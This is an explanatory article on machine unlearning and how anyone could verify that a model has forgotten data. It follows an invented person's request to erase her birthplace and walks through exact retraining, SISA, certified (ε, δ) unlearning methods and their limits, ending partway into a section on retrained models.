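# Can anyone verify that an AI model has forgotten something? Probabilistic and binary guarantees of unlearning

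## What does it mean for a model to forget, and what would count as proof?

Machine unlearning means changing or replacing a trained model so that it no longer reflects specified training data or knowledge. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Interest grew with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets people ask organisations to erase data about them. Researchers have since proposed unlearning for copyright disputes and for dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a virus. In each case, the party that runs the model (the provider) says the model has unlearned something, and another party (the verifier) wants to check.

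In an invented example, Anna Berg is a private person born in Tromsø, Norway. Three documents in a language model's training data mention her birthplace: a profile in a local newspaper, a running club's members page and a post on a family-history forum. Berg asks the provider to make the model forget where she was born.

### How a record turns into parameters

If the birthplace were stored in a database, the provider would find the row and delete it. A model has no such row because of how it is trained. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a process that starts from random weights. The program draws some examples from the data, measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in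 the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with more examples.

A language model predicts the next piece of text. When training reaches the newspaper profile, it adjusts the weights so that "Tromsø" becomes a bit more probable after the words that precede it. The next batch adjusts the same weights again, starting from where the profile left them, so every later update depends a little on the profile. Subtracting the profile's own contribution would leave its effects on those later updates in place. The program also shuffles the data, and parallel hardware adds some randomness of its own, so a second run on identical data ends with different weights. Nobody has a reliable way to measure what one record did to a large network. Bourtoule and colleagues listed this among the obstacles in 2019, and Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, still call it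 an open problem.

A model can also retain a fact independently of the sentences that taught it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies, each with a name and six attributes, including birthplace. They tested the models on phrasings that had not appeared in the same people's training biographies, so a right answer meant that the model had learned the fact and not just memorised a sentence. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued at the level of a model that had no information about any individual, before they learned which attributes belonged to which people.

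The fact may also be stored in more than one place. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for the components a model needs to answer questions about one fact in one format. In a representative experiment, on the official languages of countries, disabling those components cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats changed by at most 8%. An edit that stops the model from answering "Where is Anna Berg from?" might therefore leave it able to answer a multiple-choice version of the question.

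Some designs do give the provider rows to delete. A limited memory language model looks facts up in an outside database, and its developers train it to keep as few of them as possible in its weights. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted facts from such databases and questioned the model with the lookup switched off. It gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 trials. With the lookup on, the model sometimes recovered the answer from neighbouring entries, in 0.7% of cases on the database released with the model and in 13.6% on databases to which they had added decoys. *Engram Injection* (2026) reports a similar result for facts kept in separate memory units. Removing the units cut recall of the deleted facts from 0.98 to 0.01 and left recall of the others at 0.97. These designs help only if the developer kept the fact out of the ordinary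 weights from the start, so they cannot help Berg, whose three documents went through ordinary training.

### The retrained reference

The field's answer is to compare the model with one that never saw the data. Call the training data D. The forget set F is the part to remove, and the retain set R is everything else. A retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on R alone. Unlearning is exact, in the definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, adopt, when

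distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R).

The definition compares distributions because training is random. Suppose someone made a thousand models each way and shuffled them together. If the unlearning were exact, no test could sort them better than guessing. Exactness is therefore a property of the procedure, and nobody can determine it from a single finished model. Bourtoule and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data may have different weights, and two models trained on different data may have the same weights.

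The obvious exact method is to throw the model away and retrain on R, which for the largest models is often prohibitively expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper one, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

1. Split the training data into separate shards, with each record in one shard only.
2. Train one sub-model per shard, with no exchange of information between them.
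3. Within a shard, add the data slice by slice, and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, let the sub-models vote.
5. To delete a record, go back to the weights saved before its slice came in, and retrain that one sub-model from there without the record.

With S shards and N slices per shard, the best possible speed-up for a single deletion is (N + 1)S/2, or 510 times for 20 shards and 50 slices. The measured gains were much smaller because multiple requests fell on several shards. SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, it was 1.36 times faster, but top-five accuracy (how often the right answer was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that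 loss to about 2 points. Berg's three documents would probably fall into three different shards, so the provider would have to retrain three sub-models. The provider must also have chosen SISA before training began. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to it.

Approximate unlearning edits the existing model to resemble one retrained without the forget set. One common technique, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the model's loss on those records. Another estimates how the records influenced the weights and subtracts that estimate. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, points out that these methods adjust the model until some proxy for the data's influence goes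 down, rather than deleting the data. A minority of the methods, known as certified unlearning, come with a proof that the results are nearly indistinguishable from retraining, where two small numbers, ε and δ, define how close they must be. Nearly all such proofs apply to simpler models than the ones behind chatbots.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which documents belong in F, but Berg named only a fact. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents, including a Python file and a restaurant review. Their search caught only exact wording, and a birthplace is far easier to paraphrase than a chorus. If the provider finds the newspaper profile and the club page but misses the forum post, even a full retraining is exact only for the wrong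 forget set, and the model may well still place Berg in Tromsø.

### Three claims about one birthplace

"The model has forgotten Anna Berg's birthplace" can mean at least three things:

- **The record claim:** these documents no longer influence the parameters.
- **The knowledge claim:** the fact is no longer in the model, in any form from which someone could recover it.
- **The output claim:** the fact no longer appears in what the model produces.

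People often confuse these claims, but none of them guarantees the others. If the forum post is missed, the record claim can hold for the other two documents while the knowledge claim fails. Even with all three documents gone, the model might infer the birthplace. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model retrained without a person's data can still reveal something private about that person by combining what it learned from similar people with details that a user types in. The knowledge claim can also hold while the record claim fails. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that models fail to memorise many of the records they train on, so the model may never have learned Berg's birthplace, even though the three documents changed its weights.

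Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes the influence of data out of a model's parameters, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They observe that most unlearning methods for generative AI use suppression. The simplest kind leaves the parameters unchanged and filters the output, for example by blocking any answer that contains both "Anna Berg" and "Tromsø".

There is decent evidence that a model can keep a fact in its weights after it stops giving that fact in its answers. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another. In 54 cases, the model ended up failing every question about an earlier fact, yet the log probability it gave to a sentence stating the fact still kept a median of 69% of the rise that training had produced. The forgetting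 was a side effect of later training, so the experiment doesn't test any unlearning method. But it does mean that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence for the claim that the knowledge is gone. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adds that an unlearned fact can often still be deduced from related ones. A model that no longer names Berg's birthplace might still name the hospital where Berg was born and the city the hospital is in.

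*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why a method can remove nearly all the information an observer could learn from a model's outputs without changing the information in its internal states. The former depends on the decoder, the last stage, which turns internal states into words, while the latter depends on the layers before it.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the record claim. One of their reasons is that when tests count wrong answers as forgetting, a model that refuses every question about Berg gets a perfect score, while a model retrained without her data might sometimes guess right and score worse. Their usage has not caught on, and the output claim can be useful in its own right. Berg may not care about parameters as long as no stranger can get her birthplace out of a chatbot. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses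 with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) states that goal formally: for any query, the probability that the response reveals the target should be at most some small ε. This is hard to verify because no one can try every query.

### Yes or no, or how probably

Under a binary guarantee, the data or knowledge is either gone or not, with no error rate attached. A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a leak, or an observer's power to detect a trace, at a stated level of confidence. Grasshoff and colleagues argue that data protection law implicitly assumes the binary kind. The verification literature appears to do the same. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of the field by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), defines verification as a function that returns 1 if unlearning succeeded and 0 if it failed. But most methods produce that 1 by comparing a measurement with a threshold, and this comparison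 has an error rate whether or not anyone reports it.

A hypothesis test makes the error rates explicit. Suppose an auditor measures the probability that a model gives to "Tromsø" after the words "Anna Berg's birthplace is". The auditor trains 100 models without the three documents and 100 with them, and finds that the probability is above 2% in 5 of the models trained without the documents and 70 of those trained with them. The auditor then tests the provider's model. The null hypothesis is that it was not trained on the documents, and the auditor rejects this if the probability is above 2%. The test will wrongly flag about 5% of models that were not trained on the documents (a false positive) and miss about 30% of those that were (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

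A pass is weaker evidence of deletion than it looks. If half of 200 audited models still carry the documents, 95 of the 100 clean models will pass, but so will 30 of the others, and nearly a quarter of the passes will be wrong. An auditor who wants positive evidence of deletion should reverse the test by assuming that the documents are still there, and reject that assumption only if the reading is so low that hardly any model trained on them would produce it.

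The other basic tool is the confidence bound. Suppose the auditor draws 300 questions at random from the sort that users ask about Berg, and no answer mentions Tromsø. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, meaning that this method gives a true bound in at least 95 of every 100 such audits. With 3,000 clean answers the bound falls to about 0.1%, but no finite number of them brings it to zero. The bound also covers only questions drawn in the same way, and someone determined to extract the birthplace will not ask typical questions.

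A claim about what the provider did, such as "The provider removed these three files and ran this training program on the rest", is either true or false. For this reason, Bourtoule and colleagues treat retraining as a certificate for the data's owner, though the owner still needs some reason to believe that the run took place. Mercuri and colleagues make proof part of the definition of an unlearning algorithm, which they define as a method for updating the model paired with a certificate, a set of claims that outsiders can recompute. They leave the required strength of the certificate to outside judgement.

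### Who checks, and what they can see

Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, which need only the model's responses, and parametric ones, which usually need its weights or a record of its training. The parametric ones are generally more reliable. Whether a verifier can use them depends on access:

| Verifier | What it can usually see |
|---|---|
| Provider | Outputs and weights; training records too, if it trained the model itself |
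| User, such as Berg | Outputs only |
| Auditor | Outputs, plus whatever the provider or a contract opens up |
| Regulator | Outputs, plus whatever its legal powers let it demand |

The roles can overlap, as when Berg does her own checking, though she has the least information of anyone. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that questioning a model from outside can lead people to conclude wrongly that it holds nothing about them. The provider may lack information too, because many companies run or adapt a model that another firm trained and may never have had the training documents. Berg's request could reach a company that has the weights but no way to find the forum post.

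The provider has an interest in its model passing verification. Xue and colleagues cite work in which the same model passed one verification test and failed another, and they point out that a provider could publish only the favorable result.

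## What does a mathematical certificate of unlearning promise?

A certificate of unlearning is a proof that the models an unlearning procedure produces can differ statistically by only a limited amount from models retrained without the forget set. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, count Guo and colleagues' *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020) among the first papers to define such a certificate. The definition comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a published result can reveal about any single record used to produce it.

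### The two inequalities

An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(R) ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Train(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ S] + δ.

The first line limits the probability that training on everything and then unlearning F gives a model in S. That probability is at most e to the epsilon times the probability that training on the retain set gives a model in S, plus delta. The second line is the same bound with the two procedures swapped.

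- **Pr** is a probability over the random choices made in training and unlearning.
- **∈ S** reads "is in S". S can be any collection of models, such as all those that give "Tromsø" more than a 2% probability after "Anna Berg's birthplace is".
- **e^ε** is the largest ratio allowed between the two probabilities. The number e is about 2.718, so ε = 1 allows a ratio of 2.718.
- **δ** is a small allowance on top. He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, describe it as the small probability with which rare events may break the stricter bound.

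If ε and δ are both zero, e^ε is 1 and the inequalities require each probability to be at most the other, so the two must be equal for every S. This is the definition of exact unlearning. Full retraining meets it trivially. A provider who ignored the data and always drew the weights at random would also meet it, as *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) points out, so a certificate is no evidence that the model still works.

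The definition needs randomness. If training and unlearning each gave the same weights every time, and the two sets of weights didn't match exactly, S could contain only the unlearned model. The first inequality would then be 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ would have to be at least 1 and the certificate would be worthless. Training already has some randomness from shuffling and hardware, but nobody can calculate the resulting distribution of weights for a large network. Certified methods therefore add noise from a known distribution.

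As with exact unlearning, no single file of weights can satisfy or violate the definition. The certificate limits how much likelier a file is under one procedure than under the other. When δ is above zero, this limit is looser for individual models. By Hsu and colleagues' conversion, the ratio for a particular model can reach e^(2ε) instead of e^ε, and up to 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) of models may exceed that. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the ratio can reach 7.4 instead of 2.7, and at most about 3 in 100,000 models exceed it.

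Hsu and colleagues also compared individual unlearned and retrained models on slightly altered copies of forgotten images. For over 7% of the forgotten images in one standard dataset, the unlearned model recognised the altered copies better than the retrained model did. They consider this a privacy risk that certificates miss. It may be, but two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree on some images, so a disagreement between two particular models doesn't contradict a certificate about distributions of models.

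### What an observer can learn

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give an observer an unlearned model or a retrained one. The observer can inspect every weight and has unlimited computing power. For simplicity, suppose also that δ is zero, and that unlearning produces this exact model with probability p and retraining produces it with probability q. By Bayes's rule, the observer should assign a probability of p/(p + q) to the model being the unlearned one. The first inequality caps p at e^ε × q, so this probability cannot exceed e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

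The inequalities also limit how well any test can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. If S is the set of models that a test flags as unlearned, and the test wrongly flags 1% of retrained models, then by the first inequality it flags at most e^ε × 1% of unlearned models. At ε = 5 that bound is 148%, which rules nothing out, but the second inequality still gives a limit. The test leaves 99% of retrained models unflagged, so it must leave at least 99%/e^5, or 0.67%, of unlearned models unflagged, and can correctly flag at most 99.3% of them.

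| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Best detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer can learn almost nothing, while at ε = 5 they could become nearly certain. Both are valid certificates, so a provider who advertises "certified unlearning" without giving ε has told Berg very little. The observer's final certainty also depends on how sure they were beforehand. Evidence multiplies the odds by at most e^ε, so someone who was already 90% sure could reach 96% at ε = 1.

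The bound also applies to anything computed from the model, including a chatbot's answers. If models retrained without Berg's three documents name Tromsø 2% of the time, certified models at ε = 1 do so at most 5.4% of the time, plus δ. If the retrained models would guess Tromsø 60% of the time, the certificate allows certified models to do the same.

The bound assumes that the observer sees only the unlearned model. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) cites attacks that recover deleted data by comparing the models before and after unlearning. Retraining doesn't prevent these attacks, because the old model can still be compared with the new one. Anyone who downloaded the old weights before Berg's request can also try to recover the data from those weights alone.

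### How Guo and colleagues hide the leftovers

Guo and colleagues' method is for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an example by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a newspaper trains one to sort profiles by topic, and Berg's profile is one of 10,001 training examples. The training program looks for the weights w with the lowest total loss, plus a penalty, of strength λ, on large weights. Deleting the profile takes five steps:

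1. **Add noise in advance.** Before training, draw a random vector b, keep it secret, and add b·w (each weight times its entry in b, summed) to the loss. Then train until the gradient, the direction and steepness of the loss's slope, is zero. Call the resulting weights w*.
2. **Measure the record's pull.** At w* the pulls of all the records, the penalty and b cancel out. Without Berg's profile they no longer do. The imbalance, g, is the gradient of the profile's own loss plus its share of the penalty.
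3. **Take a Newton step.** Compute the Hessian H of the loss on the retained data, a table of how quickly the gradient changes as each weight moves. Replace w* with w* + H⁻¹g. If the loss were exactly quadratic, this one jump would land on the minimum for the retained data.
4. **Bound the leftover gradient.** The loss is not exactly quadratic, so a small gradient remains after the jump. It grows with the square of the step's length, and its worst-case bound is 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)). Here n is the number of training examples, C caps the gradient from one record, and γ caps how fast the curvature changes.
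5. **Compare it with the noise.** If the leftover is small enough for the noise in b to hide, release the new weights. If it is too large, retrain.

For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, C can be 1 and γ can be 1/4, so the worst-case bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,000 retained profiles and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 1. It would fall to about 0.01 with a million profiles, or rise to about 100 with the original 10,000 and a penalty ten times weaker. The measured leftover is often far below the worst case, and the provider can instead use a bound calculated from the actual data.

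Given the retained data and the released weights, anyone can calculate which vector b would make those weights the exact minimum. For a retrained model, the result is the b used in training, which was drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. For an unlearned model, the result is that b shifted by the leftover gradient. To tell the two models apart, an observer has to decide from a single draw whether the bell curve was centred on zero or slightly to one side, and the noise makes this hard. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise needs a standard deviation about 4.9 times the largest possible shift, and for ε = 0.1 about 49 times.

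All of this depends on the loss being convex, or bowl-shaped. A convex loss with a penalty on large weights has exactly one minimum, so there is only one possible retrained model for each b. The penalty also guarantees some curvature in every direction, which keeps the Newton step short. Because each b corresponds to one set of weights, we can compare models by comparing bell curves. A neural network's loss has many minima and is flat or curves downward in some directions, where a Newton step could be very long or go uphill. Newer methods of this type are faster but have the same requirement. The running time in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) still depends on a regularisation coefficient that must be above zero.

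One way around this is to freeze most of a neural network and unlearn only from a simple layer on top. The certificate then covers the whole model, provided that the frozen part was trained on public data that nobody wants deleted. That condition fails for Berg, whose documents were used in the main training run.

### Certificates for neural networks

For a more complicated model, the usual method is to bound the distance between the edited weights and the retrained ones, then add enough noise to hide it. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a version in which, if the distance is at most r, each weight needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at least r√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is 4.8r. Every weight gets noise of this size, so the total displacement grows with the square root of the number of weights. In a network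 with 20,000 weights, the noise would move the model about 685 times the distance it is meant to hide. With 8 billion weights, it would be about 430,000 times.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a method that doesn't require knowing the distance between the trained and retrained models. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, first shrinks the trained weights, if necessary, until the whole vector is no longer than a set radius. It then trains for some steps on the retain set, capping the length of each gradient and adding noise at each step. The proof compares the result with that of applying the same procedure to a retrained model. After shrinking, both models lie inside the same ball, so they start no further apart than its diameter. The caps limit how much further apart each step can move them, and each addition of noise makes them harder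 to tell apart. Once the certificate holds, the provider can fine-tune on the retain set without noise to recover accuracy. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because it doesn't use the forget set.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss or how the provider trained the original model. It uses a slightly different reference for comparison, a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. The definition allows this because that model was never trained on the forget set either.

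Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 weights on handwritten digits and 20,000 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They deleted a random tenth of the data and set the guarantee at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. In the CIFAR-10 run they plotted, the noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero, but it recovered quickly. The two variants of their method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. To reach 50%, the variants needed 23 and 24 passes and retraining needed 30.

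The savings mostly disappeared in a more realistic test, when they unlearned from a three-layer network on top of a frozen, publicly trained ResNet-18 (a standard image network). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining. They say the number of parameters limits how far the method can scale.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran into that limit with ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Noisy fine-tuning cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They also give a reason why such a method can't guarantee both accuracy and a saving over retraining. The certificate holds for any two starting points inside the ball, including a network with random weights. If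 the procedure reliably turned a trained network into a good unlearned one in a few steps, it would have to do nearly as well from random weights, making it just a faster way to retrain. At ε = 1, a procedure that fails 10% of the time from the trained network can fail at most about 27% of the time from a random one. The savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured are therefore a bit puzzling, because unless many of their runs failed, the same steps from random weights should have saved almost as much.

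Dolgova and Stich make two changes. They add noise to one block of weights at a time, and they replace the diameter of the ball with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. In a test that deleted one whole class from CIFAR-10, their method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.4% test accuracy, while retraining took 46.37 minutes and reached 86.1%.

The weakness is in the estimated distance, which comes from only ten pairs of training runs with and without a set of deleted data. If the provider uses the largest of the ten distances, the most it can claim at 95% confidence is that a new pair would exceed that distance less than about 26% of the time. That is weak support for a certificate with δ = 0.00001. A safety margin would help, but ten pairs give little basis for choosing its size. Dolgova and Stich acknowledge this and treat the certificate as conditional on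 the distance. If the estimate later looks too low, the provider can recalculate ε for the same run without unlearning again.

### Rewinding instead of editing

Mu and Klabjan's method unlearns from an earlier point in training. The provider trains for T steps, saves the weights from K steps before the end, and adds noise to the final model before using it. When a deletion request arrives, the provider reloads the saved weights, trains for K steps on the retain set, and adds noise again. If the provider didn't save those weights, it can solve for them step by step, as long as the original training used plain gradient descent.

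The proof follows two paths from the same starting weights, one trained on D up to the saved point and on R afterwards, and the other trained on R throughout. It bounds how far apart they can end up, using two constants: G, which caps the gradient from any record, and L, which caps how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The noise required is

σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε),

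where m is the number of deleted records out of n, and h(K) measures how much the paths can spread. If K = T, the provider has rewound to the beginning, h is zero, and the method is plain retraining without noise.

The trouble is that h grows quickly with the number of training steps. Suppose the provider deletes 1% of the data, rewinds 74% of the way, and uses a step size of 0.01/L. After 100 training steps, h is 0.62. After 1,000 steps, it is about 20,000, and the noise grows in proportion. The bound assumes that every step spreads the paths as much as L allows. Real training probably doesn't do this, but the proof can't rule it out.

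Mu and Klabjan tested a network with three hidden layers on intensive-care records and a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on photographs of 100 celebrities. They removed all the data belonging to 1% to 2% of the people, which is a more realistic test than removing a random tenth of the images. With noise of 0.01 per weight and a 74% rewind, the photograph model's test AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.953, compared with 0.984 for retraining. The intensive-care model had no measurable loss in performance.

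Those scores come from experiments that fixed the amount of noise rather than ε, so they don't show how well a model with a strong certificate would perform. The experiments also depart from the theorem. Mu and Klabjan estimated L and G by sampling, and trained on large batches because using the whole dataset at every step took too much computation. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, note that the formal analysis covers only full-batch training.

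Some recent papers try to get the same certificate with less noise. Differentially private training must protect every possible record in every possible dataset, but unlearning concerns one known retain set and one known request, so *Less Noise, Same Certificate* sets the noise based on the retain set. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) sets it based on the deleted record, and finds that the noise needed for the same certificate varies about tenfold from one record to another. An ordinary record may need far less noise than other methods add to cover the worst case.

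### Language models

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have produced an (ε, δ) certificate for editing a chatbot-sized language model after ordinary training. The closest alternative is to train with differential privacy from the start, capping each record's gradient and adding noise throughout, so that the finished model already resembles one trained without any given record. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes one such method, DP2Unlearning, and notes that the noise makes language models worse and that a provider can't add the guarantee to a model already in use.

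The guarantee also weakens when a person has several records. If a model is differentially private at ε = 1 for one document, the guarantee for Berg's three documents is ε = 3, and the observer's certainty can reach 95%. The allowance δ grows about sixtyfold. For the thousands of records that Koloskova and colleagues deleted, this approach was impractical. Differentially private training never got above 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within 50 passes, even at ε = 50, where the certificate means essentially nothing.

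*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a different guarantee, which covers a language model's answers. A separate checker tests each draft answer against the unlearning goal, such as not mentioning Berg's birthplace, and the system revises the answer until the checker accepts it. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from a sample of past cases. This could suit Berg if she cares only about what strangers can get out of the chatbot. It certifies the output claim, but her documents keep all their influence on the weights.

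### Many requests

A provider with millions of users will get deletion requests every day. Suppose each round of unlearning has a certificate with ε = 0.1. After the first round, the model is within 0.1 of one retrained without the first forget set. Processing that model in a second round can't widen this gap, but the second round adds its own error of up to 0.1, so the general guarantee after two rounds is ε = 0.2. After ten rounds it is 1, and after fifty it is 5. An observer who could reach 52.5% certainty after one round might therefore reach 99.3% after fifty. δ also grows, from 0.00001 to about 0.014 after fifty rounds.

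This is the worst case for a provider who chains certificates without using anything specific to the method. Guo and colleagues keep a running total of the leftover gradients. When the total exceeds what the noise in b can hide, the provider retrains with fresh noise and resets the total to zero. The worst-case total for a hundred deletions is a hundred times that for one deletion if the provider makes them one at a time, but ten thousand times if it removes all hundred in a single Newton step, because the leftover depends on the square of the step's size. Deletion capacity is the number of deletions a method can absorb before its error passes a set tolerance. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) defines it for networks of cooperating users.

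With Rewind-to-Delete, the provider goes back to the saved weights each time, so the guarantee depends on the total number of records deleted so far. If the noise and the rewind stay the same, ε grows at least in proportion to that total. The provider must also keep the saved weights for the next request, and those weights still reflect all the data that people have asked it to delete.

The definition that Koloskova and colleagues use covers a series of deletion requests only if nobody chooses them in response to earlier results. In practice, people often request deletion because of a model's output. If Berg made her request after a chatbot gave her birthplace, her forget set depends on the random choices that produced that chatbot, but the definition treats that set as fixed beforehand. A proof has to account for this dependence separately.

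Providers also keep adding data. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that learn new tasks between deletions, and requires the two inequalities to hold after every request in the sequence. It finds that preserving what the model learned from earlier tasks conflicts with deleting efficiently, a problem that doesn't arise when the training data is fixed.

### When an assumption fails

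The unlearning program runs as usual even when an assumption is false, and the provider can print the same ε. If the true cap on the gradients, G, is twice the sampled estimate, Rewind-to-Delete's noise is only enough to guarantee an ε twice as large as the one stated. An error in L can weaken the guarantee more because L affects the growth of h at every step. Guo and colleagues' proof assumes that training reached the exact minimum, so a provider who stopped early must account for an additional leftover gradient.

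Dolgova and Stich warn that their distance estimate holds for only one kind of deletion, and that the provider must measure it again if the kind changes. An estimate based on random deletions could be far too low for a group of records unlike anything else in the data, because removing them would move the retrained model further. A certificate based on typical records is therefore least reliable for people with uncommon histories, who may also be easier to recognise in a model.

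Statistical audits can sometimes catch a false certificate, though passing an audit doesn't prove the certificate is true. An error in the forget set is harder to catch. If the provider overlooks the forum post, the certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained one whose training data also includes it, and both may output Berg's birthplace however small ε is.

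## Does a model retrained without the data count as having forgotten?

A certificate of unlearning guarantees that a model resembles a reference model retrained without the data, so its value depends on what the reference model has forgotten. If the provider retrains without Anna Berg's three documents, the record claim holds for the new model because the documents had no influence on it. Whether the new model can give Berg's birthplace, from memory or by inference, depends on the rest of the training data.

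### What retraining takes away

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that retraining removes only the extra knowledge that a model gained from the forget set. For a single record, a standard measure of this is the memorisation score:

Pr[right answer after training on D] − Pr[right answer after training on D without the record].

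Suppose a model names Tromsø 90% of the time if its training data includes at least one of Berg's three documents, and 5% of the time if it includes none. Deleting only the newspaper profile, the club page or the forum post leaves the figure at 90%, so each document scores zero, but deleting all three lowers the figure by 85 points. If the newspaper asked the provider to unlearn only its profile, and the model had learned nothing else from it, the provider could leave the model unchanged and still match a model retrained without the profile almost perfectly.

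Triantafillou and colleagues therefore separate two goals. The first, which they call "untraining", is to match a model retrained without the forget set. The second, for which they want to reserve the word "unlearning", is to match a model that never saw any example of the concept behind the forget set. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the first goal instead, but both groups agree that reaching one goal doesn't guarantee the other.

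### Mickey Mouse without the cartoons

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does. Suppressing a model's outputs doesn't remove the data behind them, and a model may still produce unwanted outputs after the data is removed. A model is not the same as its outputs, and controlling its outputs doesn't control what people do with them. Finally, both removal and suppression can affect information that nobody meant to target. The paper uses three cases to illustrate the gap between removing data and suppressing outputs.

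The first of their cases is a phone number. A provider can retrain without any document that contains it, but the new model will still have learned what phone numbers look like and could generate that number. It is the weakest case, because a stranger learns nothing from the digits unless the model connects them to their owner.

In the second case, a user types in someone's address and demographic details, and the retrained model infers that person's health from what it learned about similar people. Retraining again wouldn't help, because the provider has already removed all the person's own records. Bogen and colleagues note that even a wrong inference may violate the person's privacy.

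The third case is CommonCanvas, an existing model that generates images from text. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, about 70 million of them according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Bogen and colleagues treat it as a model retrained without unlicensed, copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. But the training data includes people's own photographs in which the character appears, such as those taken at Disney World. CommonCanvas produced a picture that resembles him when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

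The example is slightly flawed. The photographs had no suitable captions, so the developers generated them with a model that may have learned about Mickey Mouse from copyrighted pictures. But a provider who removed every unlicensed cartoon would probably have kept the holiday photographs too.

Bogen and colleagues also warn against using a retrained model as evidence in a copyright case. A company might argue that its model would have produced the same picture without the plaintiff's work, so the work can't have been the cause. But copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the retained data. If the retrained model produces a different picture, that result is also hard to interpret, because two models trained on identical data can give different pictures for the same prompt.

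### How often deleted text comes back

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining language models from scratch. They took the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest.

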